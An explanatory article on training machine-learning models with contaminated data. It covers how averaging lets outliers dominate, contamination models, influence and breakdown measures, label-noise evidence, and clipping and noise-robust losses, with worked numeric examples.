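# Training on contaminated data: limiting the influence of outliers by changing how losses are combined

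## Why a few bad examples can dominate an average

Outlier-robust training is a branch of machine learning and statistics that studies how to fit models to data that is partly wrong. Most large data sets contain some bad examples because sensors fail, hurried annotators pick the wrong category, and people sometimes plant misleading material on purpose. Standard training minimises the model's average error over all the data, and a single extreme enough value can move an average by any amount. Outlier-robust methods therefore combine the errors in some other way.

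An example is one item of training data. In supervised learning, it consists of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, the answer the model should produce. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example i. The gradient of that loss, ∇ℓᵢ(θ), is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training a neural network consists mostly of repeating that step.

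A data set of n examples yields n losses, while minimisation works on a single number. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, therefore separate the individual loss, which scores the model on one example, from the aggregate loss, which combines the scores. The usual practice, they note, is to choose the individual loss with some care and then take the average. The function that does the combining is the aggregation rule. With the average as the rule, training becomes empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, write as minimising

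R(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)].

"Risk" here means the expected loss on new examples, and "empirical" means that the average loss over the sample serves as an estimate of it. The estimate is sound as long as the sample comes from the distribution that the model should learn.

### Six readings and one bad one

Suppose six readings of the same quantity are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10. The first five average 1.0, and the sixth looks like it has a misplaced decimal point. The model is a single number θ that estimates the quantity, and the loss on a reading x is ½(x−θ)², with gradient θ−x. ERM minimizes the average loss, so it chooses the θ at which the six gradients sum to zero. This is the mean, 15/6 = 2.5, and the nearest reading, 1.2, is 1.3 away from it.

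| Reading | Loss at θ = 1.0 | Gradient at θ = 1.0 | Loss at θ = 2.5 | Gradient at θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 1.445 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.280 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.0 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.005 | −0.1 | 0.980 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.020 | −0.2 | 0.845 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 40.500 | −9.0 | 28.125 | −7.5 |
| Average | 6.758 | −1.5 | 5.633 | 0.0 |

At θ = 1.0, the bad reading accounts for 40.5 of the total loss of 40.55. Moving θ to 2.5 raises the average loss on the five good readings more than a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.135, but it lowers the loss on the bad reading by more than 12, so the overall average still falls. The overall average is lowest at θ = 2.5, so a better optimiser would only reach that value faster.

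There is also no limit to how far one bad reading can move the estimate. If the last reading is x, the ERM solution is (5 + x)/6, so changing that reading from 10 to 1,000 raises the estimate from 2.5 to 167.5.

### Equal weights, unequal contributions

For a wide range of aggregation rules, the gradient that drives training has the form

g(θ) = w₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + w₂∇ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ).

When the rule is a differentiable function A of the n losses, the chain rule gives each example the weight wᵢ = ∂A/∂ℓᵢ. ERM sets every wᵢ to 1/n, but each example contributes its weight times its gradient, and gradients can differ enormously in size. At θ = 1.0, the gradients of the five good readings cancel, so the entire −1.5 in the table comes from the sixth.

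One remedy is to change the loss of each example. If the absolute error |x−θ| replaces ½(x−θ)², every gradient becomes +1 or −1, however far away the reading lies. The minimiser is then the median, which for these six readings is any value between 1.0 and 1.1 (by convention the midpoint, 1.05). Huber's loss combines the two by being quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The other remedy is to keep the squared error and change the weights. If the highest-loss reading has a weight of zero and the other five each have a weight of 1/5, the solution is exactly 1.0.

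Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, object that a modified loss is specific to its problem and must be tailored again for each new task. An aggregation rule works on a list of losses, so the same rule can in principle serve regression, classification and language modelling. Their method keeps the task's existing loss and replaces the uniform weights 1/n with weights that shrink exponentially as the loss grows. Some methods fit both descriptions, such as capping each loss and then averaging. Weights based on losses also depend on the current θ. Once a neural network has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that example is no longer large, so the weights no longer reduce the example's influence.

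### Where the bad examples come from

How much protection a rule offers depends on the kind of contamination. The contamination rate ε is the fraction of training examples that do not come from the distribution P that the model should learn. Osama and colleagues, citing an older textbook, put it between 1 and 10% in routine data sets, and higher where people collected the data carelessly or under time pressure. One of the six readings is contaminated, a rate of about 17%, which is high but plausible.

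The older of the two standard models is a mixture and bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber. Every training example comes from

(1−ε)P + εQ,

which is to say from P with probability 1−ε and otherwise from some other distribution Q. Nothing restricts Q. But whoever chooses it does so without seeing the sample, and can add bad examples without removing good ones.

In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects all n examples drawn from P and replaces up to εn of them with anything it chooses. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points to two advantages over Huber's adversary, which are that this one sees the sample before acting and can delete examples as well as add them. To show the harm deletion can do, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a distribution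 that puts probability ε on its mean and zero probability on every other point. On clean data the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that repeats. An adversary who replaces all the repeats removes the information that identified the mean.

Real cases often fall between the two models. Errors from tired annotators roughly fit a Huber mixture. An attacker who can publish web pages but cannot remove other people's may study the data in advance but can only add to it. Both models describe contamination of the training data only. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) stress that such contamination is distinct from a shift between training and deployment, which happens after the learner has chosen a model and requires different protection.

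Collecting more data of the same quality does not solve the problem. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for normal distributions. If two normal distributions have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, an adversary can pick a Q for each so that the two mixtures are identical. No procedure can then tell which mean is the true one, even from infinitely many examples, so some error of order ε is unavoidable. If all one knows about P is that its standard deviation is at most σ, the unavoidable error grows to order σ√ε. At 1% contamination, that is a tenth of σ rather than a hundredth, ignoring constants.

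### Measuring how far an estimate can move

Statisticians have two standard measures of sensitivity to bad data. The influence function describes what a very small amount of contamination does. Let T(F) be the estimate that a procedure T produces from a distribution F, and mix into F a small mass s located at the point x, written Δₓ. The influence of x is the rate at which the estimate moves:

IF(x) = limit, as s → 0, of [T((1−s)F + sΔₓ) − T(F)] / s.

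Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, works it out for both the mean and the median. For the mean it is x minus the mean of F, which grows without bound as x moves away. For the median it is ±1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of F at its median m. The sign depends on which side of the median x falls, and the distance makes no difference. In the running example, take F to be the five good readings. A reading at 10 has an influence of 9 on the mean, and mixing it in with mass 1/6 moves the mean by 9/6 = 1.5, from 1.0 to 2.5. (The agreement is exact because the mean is linear in F. For most estimators the influence function is only an approximation when the mass is this large.)

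The same idea carries over to training. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025) explain in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* that, for any estimator that minimises an average loss, an example's influence equals its loss gradient multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every example. If the gradients are unbounded, the influence of a single example under ERM is also unbounded.

The breakdown point, which deals with large amounts of contamination, is the smallest fraction of the examples that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n readings it is 1/n, since one replacement is enough. For the median of the six readings it is 3/6, because two replacements leave the estimate within the range of the remaining values, but three can move it arbitrarily far. In Loh's notes, it is instead the largest fraction that an estimator can withstand, which expresses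 the same idea but makes the figure for the mean 0. The breakdown point can't exceed one half for any estimator that shifts along with the data.

A high breakdown point means that it takes many bad observations to make an estimate infinite, but fewer can make it useless. The breakdown point considers only the worst conceivable outcome, which is also why Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, find it very pessimistic. They count how many observations someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, and measure how far m changes can move it. For the median of the six readings, one change can shift the estimate by at most 0.1. Two changes can shift it from 1.05 to 5.6, because one reading is already bad and two more make half of them bad.

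Outliers can do more damage when there are many parameters. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, extending the median to d dimensions by taking it separately in each coordinate can give an error of order ε√d, which at d = 10,000 is a hundred times the one-dimensional error. They also stress that in high dimensions, contaminated examples can shift the mean substantially even when none of them looks unusual on its own. This is a serious problem for any rule that looks for large losses one example at a time.

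### Whether to replace the average

ERM is worth replacing because it can lose much more accuracy on contaminated data than a robust rule loses on clean data. Suppose 100 readings come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. On clean data the standard error is 0.10 for the mean and about 0.125 for the median. If 10% of the readings instead sit five standard deviations to one side, the mean shifts by 0.5 on average, whereas by Loh's formula the median's long-run bias under 10% Huber contamination cannot exceed 0.14, whatever the contaminating distribution Q. Cleaning the data before averaging may well be enough where a person can check every example. But Loh points out that several outliers can mask one another, and that they are hard to recognise without a reasonably robust fit to compare them with. A robust aggregation rule builds that comparison into training.

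One argument for keeping ERM is that the average is very hard to beat on clean data. Kamath notes that the mean achieves the best possible error rate assuming only bounded variance. For normal data, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the median of 100 readings is about as precise as the mean of 64. ERM also has no extra parameter, while each alternative has a threshold, a fraction or a temperature that somebody has to set, usually without knowing ε. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a tutorial with wireless applications, also lists additional computation as a drawback of the alternatives. A robust rule may also estimate the wrong quantity. The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean even when every example is genuine, and a rule that discounts large losses will discount correct but rare examples along with the errors. Someone with a few thousand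 carefully checked labels therefore has little reason to give up the average, though the argument for doing so gets stronger as the origin of the data becomes less certain.

Alternatives to the plain average fall into five families. Clipping caps the loss or gradient of any single example. Trimming drops a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest losses, and the closely related self-paced learning postpones them until the model has fitted the easier ones. MentorNet and similar methods learn how much weight to give each example, using a second network or a small set of examples with verified labels. Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces the plain average with an exponential one, in which a single parameter reduces or increases the influence of high losses. Min-max objectives minimise the worst loss instead of the average, which protects rare but correct examples but makes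 contaminated ones more damaging.

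## Judging what a large loss means

Nearly every alternative to the plain average uses the size of an example's loss to set how much that example counts. Rules that reduce the influence of high-loss examples rely on the small-loss assumption, which is that at some stage of training, contaminated examples have larger losses than correct ones. Rules that increase it assume nearly the opposite, that most large losses belong to hard examples, which are correct examples the current model gets wrong. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the data, the model and the stage of training.

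Most of the evidence comes from classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy. This is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label in the data set. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. Training usually makes many passes over the data, known as epochs, so each example has a series of losses.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

A large network can bring the loss on a wrong label down to almost nothing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their main network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, with test accuracy at the 10% that guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, training accuracy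 on random labels reached 95.2%. Nothing in the images predicted those labels, so the networks must have fitted them one by one. This is memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures it for an example i with label yᵢ as

mem(i) = P(model predicts yᵢ, with i in the training set) − P(model predicts yᵢ, with i left out).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because the label was in its training data.

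Networks tend to fit correct labels before incorrect ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training data in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

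A small calculation shows why this is expected and when the gap should be narrow. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, and that the network has so far learned only what similar images have in common. Its best prediction is then the proportion of each label among similar images. If the errors are random, 60% of those labels are correct and each of the nine wrong classes has about 4.4%. The loss is then −ln 0.6 = 0.5 on a correct label and −ln 0.044 = 3.1 on a wrong one. If the wrong labels are all the same class, the loss on each is only −ln 0.4 = 0.9. Once such errors outnumber the correct labels, the wrong labels have the lower loss. Memorisation later brings all these losses towards zero. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) contains a proof that the same two phases occur even in simple linear models.

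Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found the early gap in four quite different settings:

- CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors.
- CIFAR-10 with 40% systematic errors, where all the wrong labels in a class name the same other class.
- An image generator trained on 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing, with the digits as the good data.
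- CIFAR-10 with 250 backdoor images, each carrying a small watermark and a false label, which teach the model to give that label to anything with the watermark.

In all four cases, the model was more accurate on the good examples than on the bad ones early in training. The paper builds a trimming method on this observation but does not explain why networks behave this way or when they would not.

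Networks can fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 113 with random wrong answers mixed in, and in the first epochs the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. They attribute this to the larger gradient that a wrong label can produce, which is also how the one bad reading dominated the average in the previous section. The lead was more pronounced when fewer labels were wrong, which matters because low error rates are the usual case. But these runs computed every update from the full training set, whereas most practical training uses small random batches, so this is probably an exception to the rule that networks fit correct labels first.

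### Models that see most examples once

Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times. In a single pass, the loss on a document is computed before the model trains on it, so it works like a test loss, and memorisation cannot have lowered it unless the model has already seen a duplicate. Web text contains many duplicates. Wrong examples therefore probably keep their large losses for longer than in many-epoch training.

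There is little direct evidence. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the familiar two stages in language models trained on reasoning problems with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. But those models learned to reproduce the wrong answers almost perfectly, which would be unlikely after a single pass over the data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports instead that most memorisation mechanisms formed early, in parallel with generalisation, and that later training mainly refined and maintained them. If that holds widely, there is no early period in which a large model has learned the patterns but none of the exceptions.

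Studies of random noise in pretraining data measure how much it harms the whole model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and training did not collapse even at 20%. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) did see training diverge in models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, and the probability of divergence depended on the type and amount of noise and on model size. Both findings can hold if noise usually raises the loss only slightly but occasionally makes training diverge. Random text is also easy for a loss-based rule to detect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the expected loss on uniformly random tokens is at least ln 50,000 = 10.8 each, far above that of ordinary prose. A fluent false sentence,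 however, may have an ordinary loss throughout training.

### Five sources of a large loss

| Source | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random label error | Large | Small after memorisation |
| Gross error in an input or target | Usually large | Large if the model cannot fit it, otherwise small |
| Systematic mislabelling | Somewhat larger than for correct labels, or no larger | Small |
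| Correct but rare example | Large | Small after memorisation |
| Poison | Depends on the design | Small if the attack works |

The loss on a gross error depends most on what the model can fit. Under ERM, the reading with the misplaced decimal point keeps a large loss because a single number cannot match all six readings. A large network could match them all, so the loss would not stay large. The loss on damaged inputs is less predictable. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that networks began to fit images of random pixels sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because random images are easier to tell apart. They replaced the whole data set, so the result may not apply to a few corrupt files, but it suggests that the loss on an unreadable image can fall before the loss on a clear, mislabelled one.

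Systematic mislabelling is harder to detect than random error, as the calculation above suggests, and people's mistakes tend to be systematic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human annotations of the CIFAR images with synthetic errors at the same rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to annotators mislabelling misleading or ambiguous pictures. A wrong label is easier to fit when the picture looks like the wrong class.

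A backdoor poison has a label that contradicts the picture, so its loss may be large at first. But the watermark predicts the false label perfectly, and the network soon learns to associate the two. After ordinary training, Shen and Sanghavi's networks gave the attacker's label to 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Some attackers also design poisons whose loss is never large, and these can't be detected from the loss.

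### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured natural error rates in ten widely used data sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and five paid reviewers checked each one, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

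| Data set | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten data sets was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm passed over. For most of the sets, the figures cover only the test portion (the validation portion for ImageNet), whose labels people often assume are correct. The figures for QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews cover the whole data set because neither has a separate test portion. The errors were mostly systematic.

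Cheaper labelling gives much higher label error rates. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists 18.51% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs. For CIFAR-10N, a relabelling of CIFAR-10 by several annotators per image, it lists 9.01% when their answers are combined and 40.21% in the worst-case version. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) cite expert disagreement rates of 10% to 40% in dermatology and pathology.

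### Why loss cannot separate wrong from rare

An example has a large loss when its label differs from what the rest of the data would lead the model to predict. This can happen because the label is wrong, or because the label is right but the data contains few similar examples. Both cases can produce the same loss, so reducing the weight of high-loss examples reduces the influence of rare correct examples as well as errors, and increasing their weight increases the influence of both.

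One might hope that the rare examples do not matter much. Feldman's argument is that they often do. He models the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, whose frequencies have a long tail. In a sample of n examples, many groups turn up exactly once. Some of these groups have a frequency of around 1/n, and memorising the single example then improves predictions for the whole group. Others are so rare that memorising their example gains nothing. From one example there is no way to tell which kind of group it came from, so a learner that wants the benefit has to memorise both. In the basic version, with correct labels, the expected error obeys

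error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ · E[number of single-example groups that the model fails to fit],

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman computes this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the i-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error.

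The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example comes from a group with many members, the others show what its label should be, so memorising the error is unnecessary and can do harm. If it is the only member of its group, no other example shows that the label is wrong, and the learner does best to memorise it as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The small-loss assumption is therefore more reliable for examples from large groups than for rare ones.

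Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and estimating mem(i) for every example. About 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but the highly memorised examples were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones, so the correctly labelled ones probably help accuracy more than the average for the group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

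Weakening the influence of high-loss examples can do harm in medical image classification, where rare classes are often the ones that matter. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested Co-teaching, in which two networks each pick low-loss examples for the other to train on. On a set of skin-lesion images with 20% wrong labels, the correct examples of two minority classes had larger losses than most of the wrongly labelled examples. Co-teaching discarded all of these correct examples early on and scored zero on both classes. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training. Li and Wang found a similar problem on a different skin-lesion set with 40% systematic errors. Recall, the share of a class that the model recognises, was 0% for the three rarest classes. Overall accuracy was still 68%, so anyone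 looking only at that figure could easily have missed the problem. The problem did not occur on a balanced set of blood-cell images.

Strengthening the influence of large losses has the opposite fault, because it can pull the estimate towards outliers. In the running example, minimising the largest of the six losses gives θ = (0.8 + 10)/2 = 5.4, which is even further from the good readings than the mean of 2.5.

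The largest losses are not necessarily mostly errors. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) examines preference data, in which each label records which of two answers someone preferred. Training on the most difficult examples made the model worse, and reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not help. Since reversing the labels also makes the correct ones wrong, this result rules out that most of them were wrong to begin with, but a quarter of them could have been.

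### Evidence beyond the current loss

An example's history during training contains more information than a single loss value. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions for mislabelled images disagree with the given label through most of training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images alternate between agreeing and disagreeing with it. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) train a network on half the data until it fits every example, continue training on the other half, and record when it starts to get each of the original examples wrong. The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half contains similar images with correct labels, but it forgets rare examples slowly, because little in the second half contradicts them.

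On CIFAR-10 with 10% random errors, forgetting time separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from ordinary training history. (AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong label above a random correct one.) Of the methods here, forgetting time is the best at distinguishing wrong labels from rare examples, but the errors in this test were random. If annotators make the same systematic mistake in both halves of the data, training on the second half will reinforce it. Training history can also be uninformative. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) describes a text-classification task in which the losses of correct and mislabelled examples coincided throughout training.

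Agreement between models helps correct chance errors from a single training run. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2020) changed 45% of the labels in each class to one other class. They then compared one network choosing its own low-loss examples with groups of up to 13 networks choosing for one another. The share of chosen examples with correct labels rose from 68% to 88% on CIFAR-10, and from 59% to 70% on CIFAR-100. They warn that agreement can also magnify errors early in training. Networks with the same data and design will probably misjudge the same rare class, and adding more of them won't correct this.

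A label that conflicts with a model's prediction is often correct. Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm selected labels that conflicted with the predictions of models not trained on them, and the reviewers found only 51% of these to be wrong, on average across the data sets. The false alarms included a photograph taken from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an airplane, and a close-up of part of a sewing machine. Li and Wang recommend keeping examples whose label matches the model's prediction, because they consider this signal steadier across types of error. In their comparison, however, picking the same number of examples by low loss gave a higher share of correct labels under both random errors (95% against 82%) and systematic ones (82% against 79%).

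The size of an example's gradient adds little information beyond its loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the given label. It shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of that label, whether or not the label is right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) confirms that gradient size stops separating wrong labels from correct ones when the loss does. After forty epochs, the losses of wrong labels overlapped those of correct ones, as did their scores on a measure based on the network's internal features. A score that compares the given label with an alternative one still separated most wrong labels from correct ones.

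Wrong labels cannot distort features from a model that never trained on them, but the loss of a classifier trained on those features is still a poor guide to which labels are wrong. When Li and Wang trained a small classifier on such fixed features, the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. They put the usual overlap at 20% to 30% when part of the underlying model is trainable.

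### Checks before choosing a rule

One way to check how well a data set fits the small-loss assumption is to train with the plain average of the losses, save every example's loss after each epoch, and plot the distributions. A second hump at high losses that shrinks during training suggests that the network is memorising those examples' labels. The losses are most informative when the humps are furthest apart. If there is only ever one hump, a threshold on the loss is unlikely to separate clean examples from contaminated ones. If the model makes only one pass over the data, each example's loss should be saved before the update on that example.

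The next step is to inspect by hand the 1% of examples with the largest losses at that stage, along with a random sample of the same size. For a data set of 50,000, each set contains 500 examples. The reviewer sorts both sets into wrong, unreadable, correct but unusual, and impossible to decide. If 250 of the high-loss examples are wrong, the share is 50%, give or take about 4 points. The random sample gives an estimate of the contamination rate. If 30 of its 500 labels are wrong, the estimate is 6%, give or take 2 points. If most of the high-loss examples turn out to be correct, reducing their influence is likely to do more harm than good.

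A final check is to break the high-loss examples down by class, and by any other group that matters, such as hospital, language or camera. If a class makes up 2% of the 50,000 examples but 30% of the 500 with the largest losses, dropping the top 1% would remove 150 of its 1,000 examples, or 15% of the class. If the inspection shows that those labels are wrong, the class needs relabelling, but if they are right, a single threshold is unsuitable for all classes.

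## Capping what one example can contribute

Clipping is the simplest change to the plain average, and most deep-learning code already contains some form of it. But the word covers several operations that behave quite differently on contaminated data, and the most common one offers little protection.

### Three kinds of clipping

Clipping replaces each example's loss ℓ with min(ℓ, c). The clipped loss is constant when ℓ is above c, so its gradient is zero and the example has no effect on the next step.

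Linearising the loss keeps high-loss examples in training but limits their gradients. For an error r = x − θ and a threshold δ, Huber's loss is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − ½δ² otherwise.

The size of the gradient grows with the error up to δ and then stays constant. For a model with one parameter, this is the same as clipping each example's gradient at δ.

Clipping the batch gradient limits the length of the average gradient g over a batch, the small set of examples that training code averages over before each step. If the length ‖g‖ is above a threshold τ, the code uses τg/‖g‖ instead. This shortens the step but keeps its direction, because every example's contribution shrinks by the same factor.

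Suppose the gradients of four examples are 1, 1, 1 and −97. Their average is −23.5, and batch clipping at 1 turns it into −1, which still has the sign of the extreme example. Clipping each gradient at 1 before averaging gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5, which has the sign of the majority.

The six readings from the first section (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10) show where each rule ends up:

| Rule | Gradient of a distant reading | Estimate |
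|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Grows with distance | 2.5 |
| Batch clipping at 1, all six in one batch | Shrinks by the same factor as the others | 2.5 |
| Huber's loss, threshold 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Loss clipping at 2 | 0 | 1.0 from a start at 2.5; 10 from a start at 10 |

Batch clipping changes only how fast training reaches 2.5, because the average gradient is zero there with or without clipping. Under Huber's loss with a threshold of 1, the gradients sum to zero when 5θ − 5 − 1 = 0, so θ = 1.2. The estimate stays at 1.2 if the bad reading moves from 10 to 1,000, but some bias remains. For any threshold δ between 0.25 and 7.5, the estimate is 1 + δ/5, so a smaller threshold in that range gives less bias. At 7.5, the estimate equals the mean, 2.5.

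Loss clipping removes the bias completely if training starts from a suitable estimate. At 2.5, only the bad reading has a loss above the cap of 2, so only the good readings affect the estimate. At 10, the bad reading has zero loss and the good readings all have losses above 38, so the gradient is zero and the estimate stays at 10. Between 3.2 and 8, every reading's loss is above the cap, so the gradient is also zero. The average clipped loss is much lower at 1.0 than at 10 (0.34 against 1.67), but gradient descent starting from 10 never reaches 1.0. Loss clipping therefore needs a reasonable starting point, such as the median or a partly trained model.

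With one example per batch, batch clipping and per-example clipping are identical. With larger batches, batch clipping can protect only by shortening the steps from batches that contain outliers. At 1% contamination, about 28% of random batches of 128 contain no contaminated examples, so those batches gain some influence relative to the rest. At 5%, only about one batch in 700 is clean. Per-example clipping doesn't depend on having clean batches, but it needs each example's gradient separately, which usually takes extra time or memory. It is common in privacy-preserving training, which also aims to limit the influence of any one record.

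### Losses that level off

In classification, the cross-entropy loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. This loss has no upper limit, and every tenfold fall in p adds about 2.3 to it. Its gradient is −(1/p)∇p, and the factor 1/p is 100 at p = 0.01 but only about 1.1 at p = 0.9. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out that this emphasis on badly fitted examples is desirable on clean data but can make a network overfit wrong labels.

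One way to avoid the problem is to find a loss whose best model is the same with and without label errors. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a sufficient condition. They call a loss L symmetric if its values for all k possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the model f predicts:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C.

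Suppose that a fraction η of the labels switch at random to one of the other k − 1 classes. If L is the loss on the true label, the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1−η)L + [η/(k−1)]·(C − L) = ηC/(k−1) + [1 − ηk/(k−1)]·L.

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The factor multiplying L is positive as long as η < (k−1)/k, so whichever model minimises the expected loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones. With ten classes, this holds for noise rates below 90%.

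Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. For a classifier it equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label, and its sum over ten possible labels is always 18. The same sum for cross-entropy is 23.0 if the model assigns every class a probability of 0.1, but 41.5 if it assigns one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Under cross-entropy, random label errors therefore raise the loss of a confident model more than that of an unsure one, even when the confident model is right.

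The proof concerns the expected loss over unlimited data. A network that can memorise its training set can reach zero MAE even on the wrong labels. For errors that depend on the class, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee also requires that some model has zero loss on clean data, and that the correct label is more common in each class than any single wrong one. In their experiments with 60% random errors, MAE still outperformed cross-entropy, with test accuracy of 98.0% against 58.9% on MNIST and 53.3% against 30.8% on CIFAR-10.

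The price of this robustness is slow learning. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs with MAE, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.9% in seven. Their compromise is generalised cross-entropy (GCE),

L_q = (1 − p^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and becomes 1 − p, half of MAE, at q = 1. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. GCE is therefore also an aggregation rule: it keeps cross-entropy as the individual loss and gives each example a weight proportional to p^q. (A negative tilt, the subject of a later section, also makes weights fall as losses rise.)

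A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the score of the given label. It includes two capped losses discussed below.

| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Half of MAE | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
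| Partly linearised cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truncated GCE, cut-off 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like every rule that discounts large losses, these alternatives to cross-entropy also slow learning from hard but correct examples. The effect is greatest at the start of training. A new network with 100 classes gives each label a probability p of about 0.01, which makes the gradient of the loss 1 − p about a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient.

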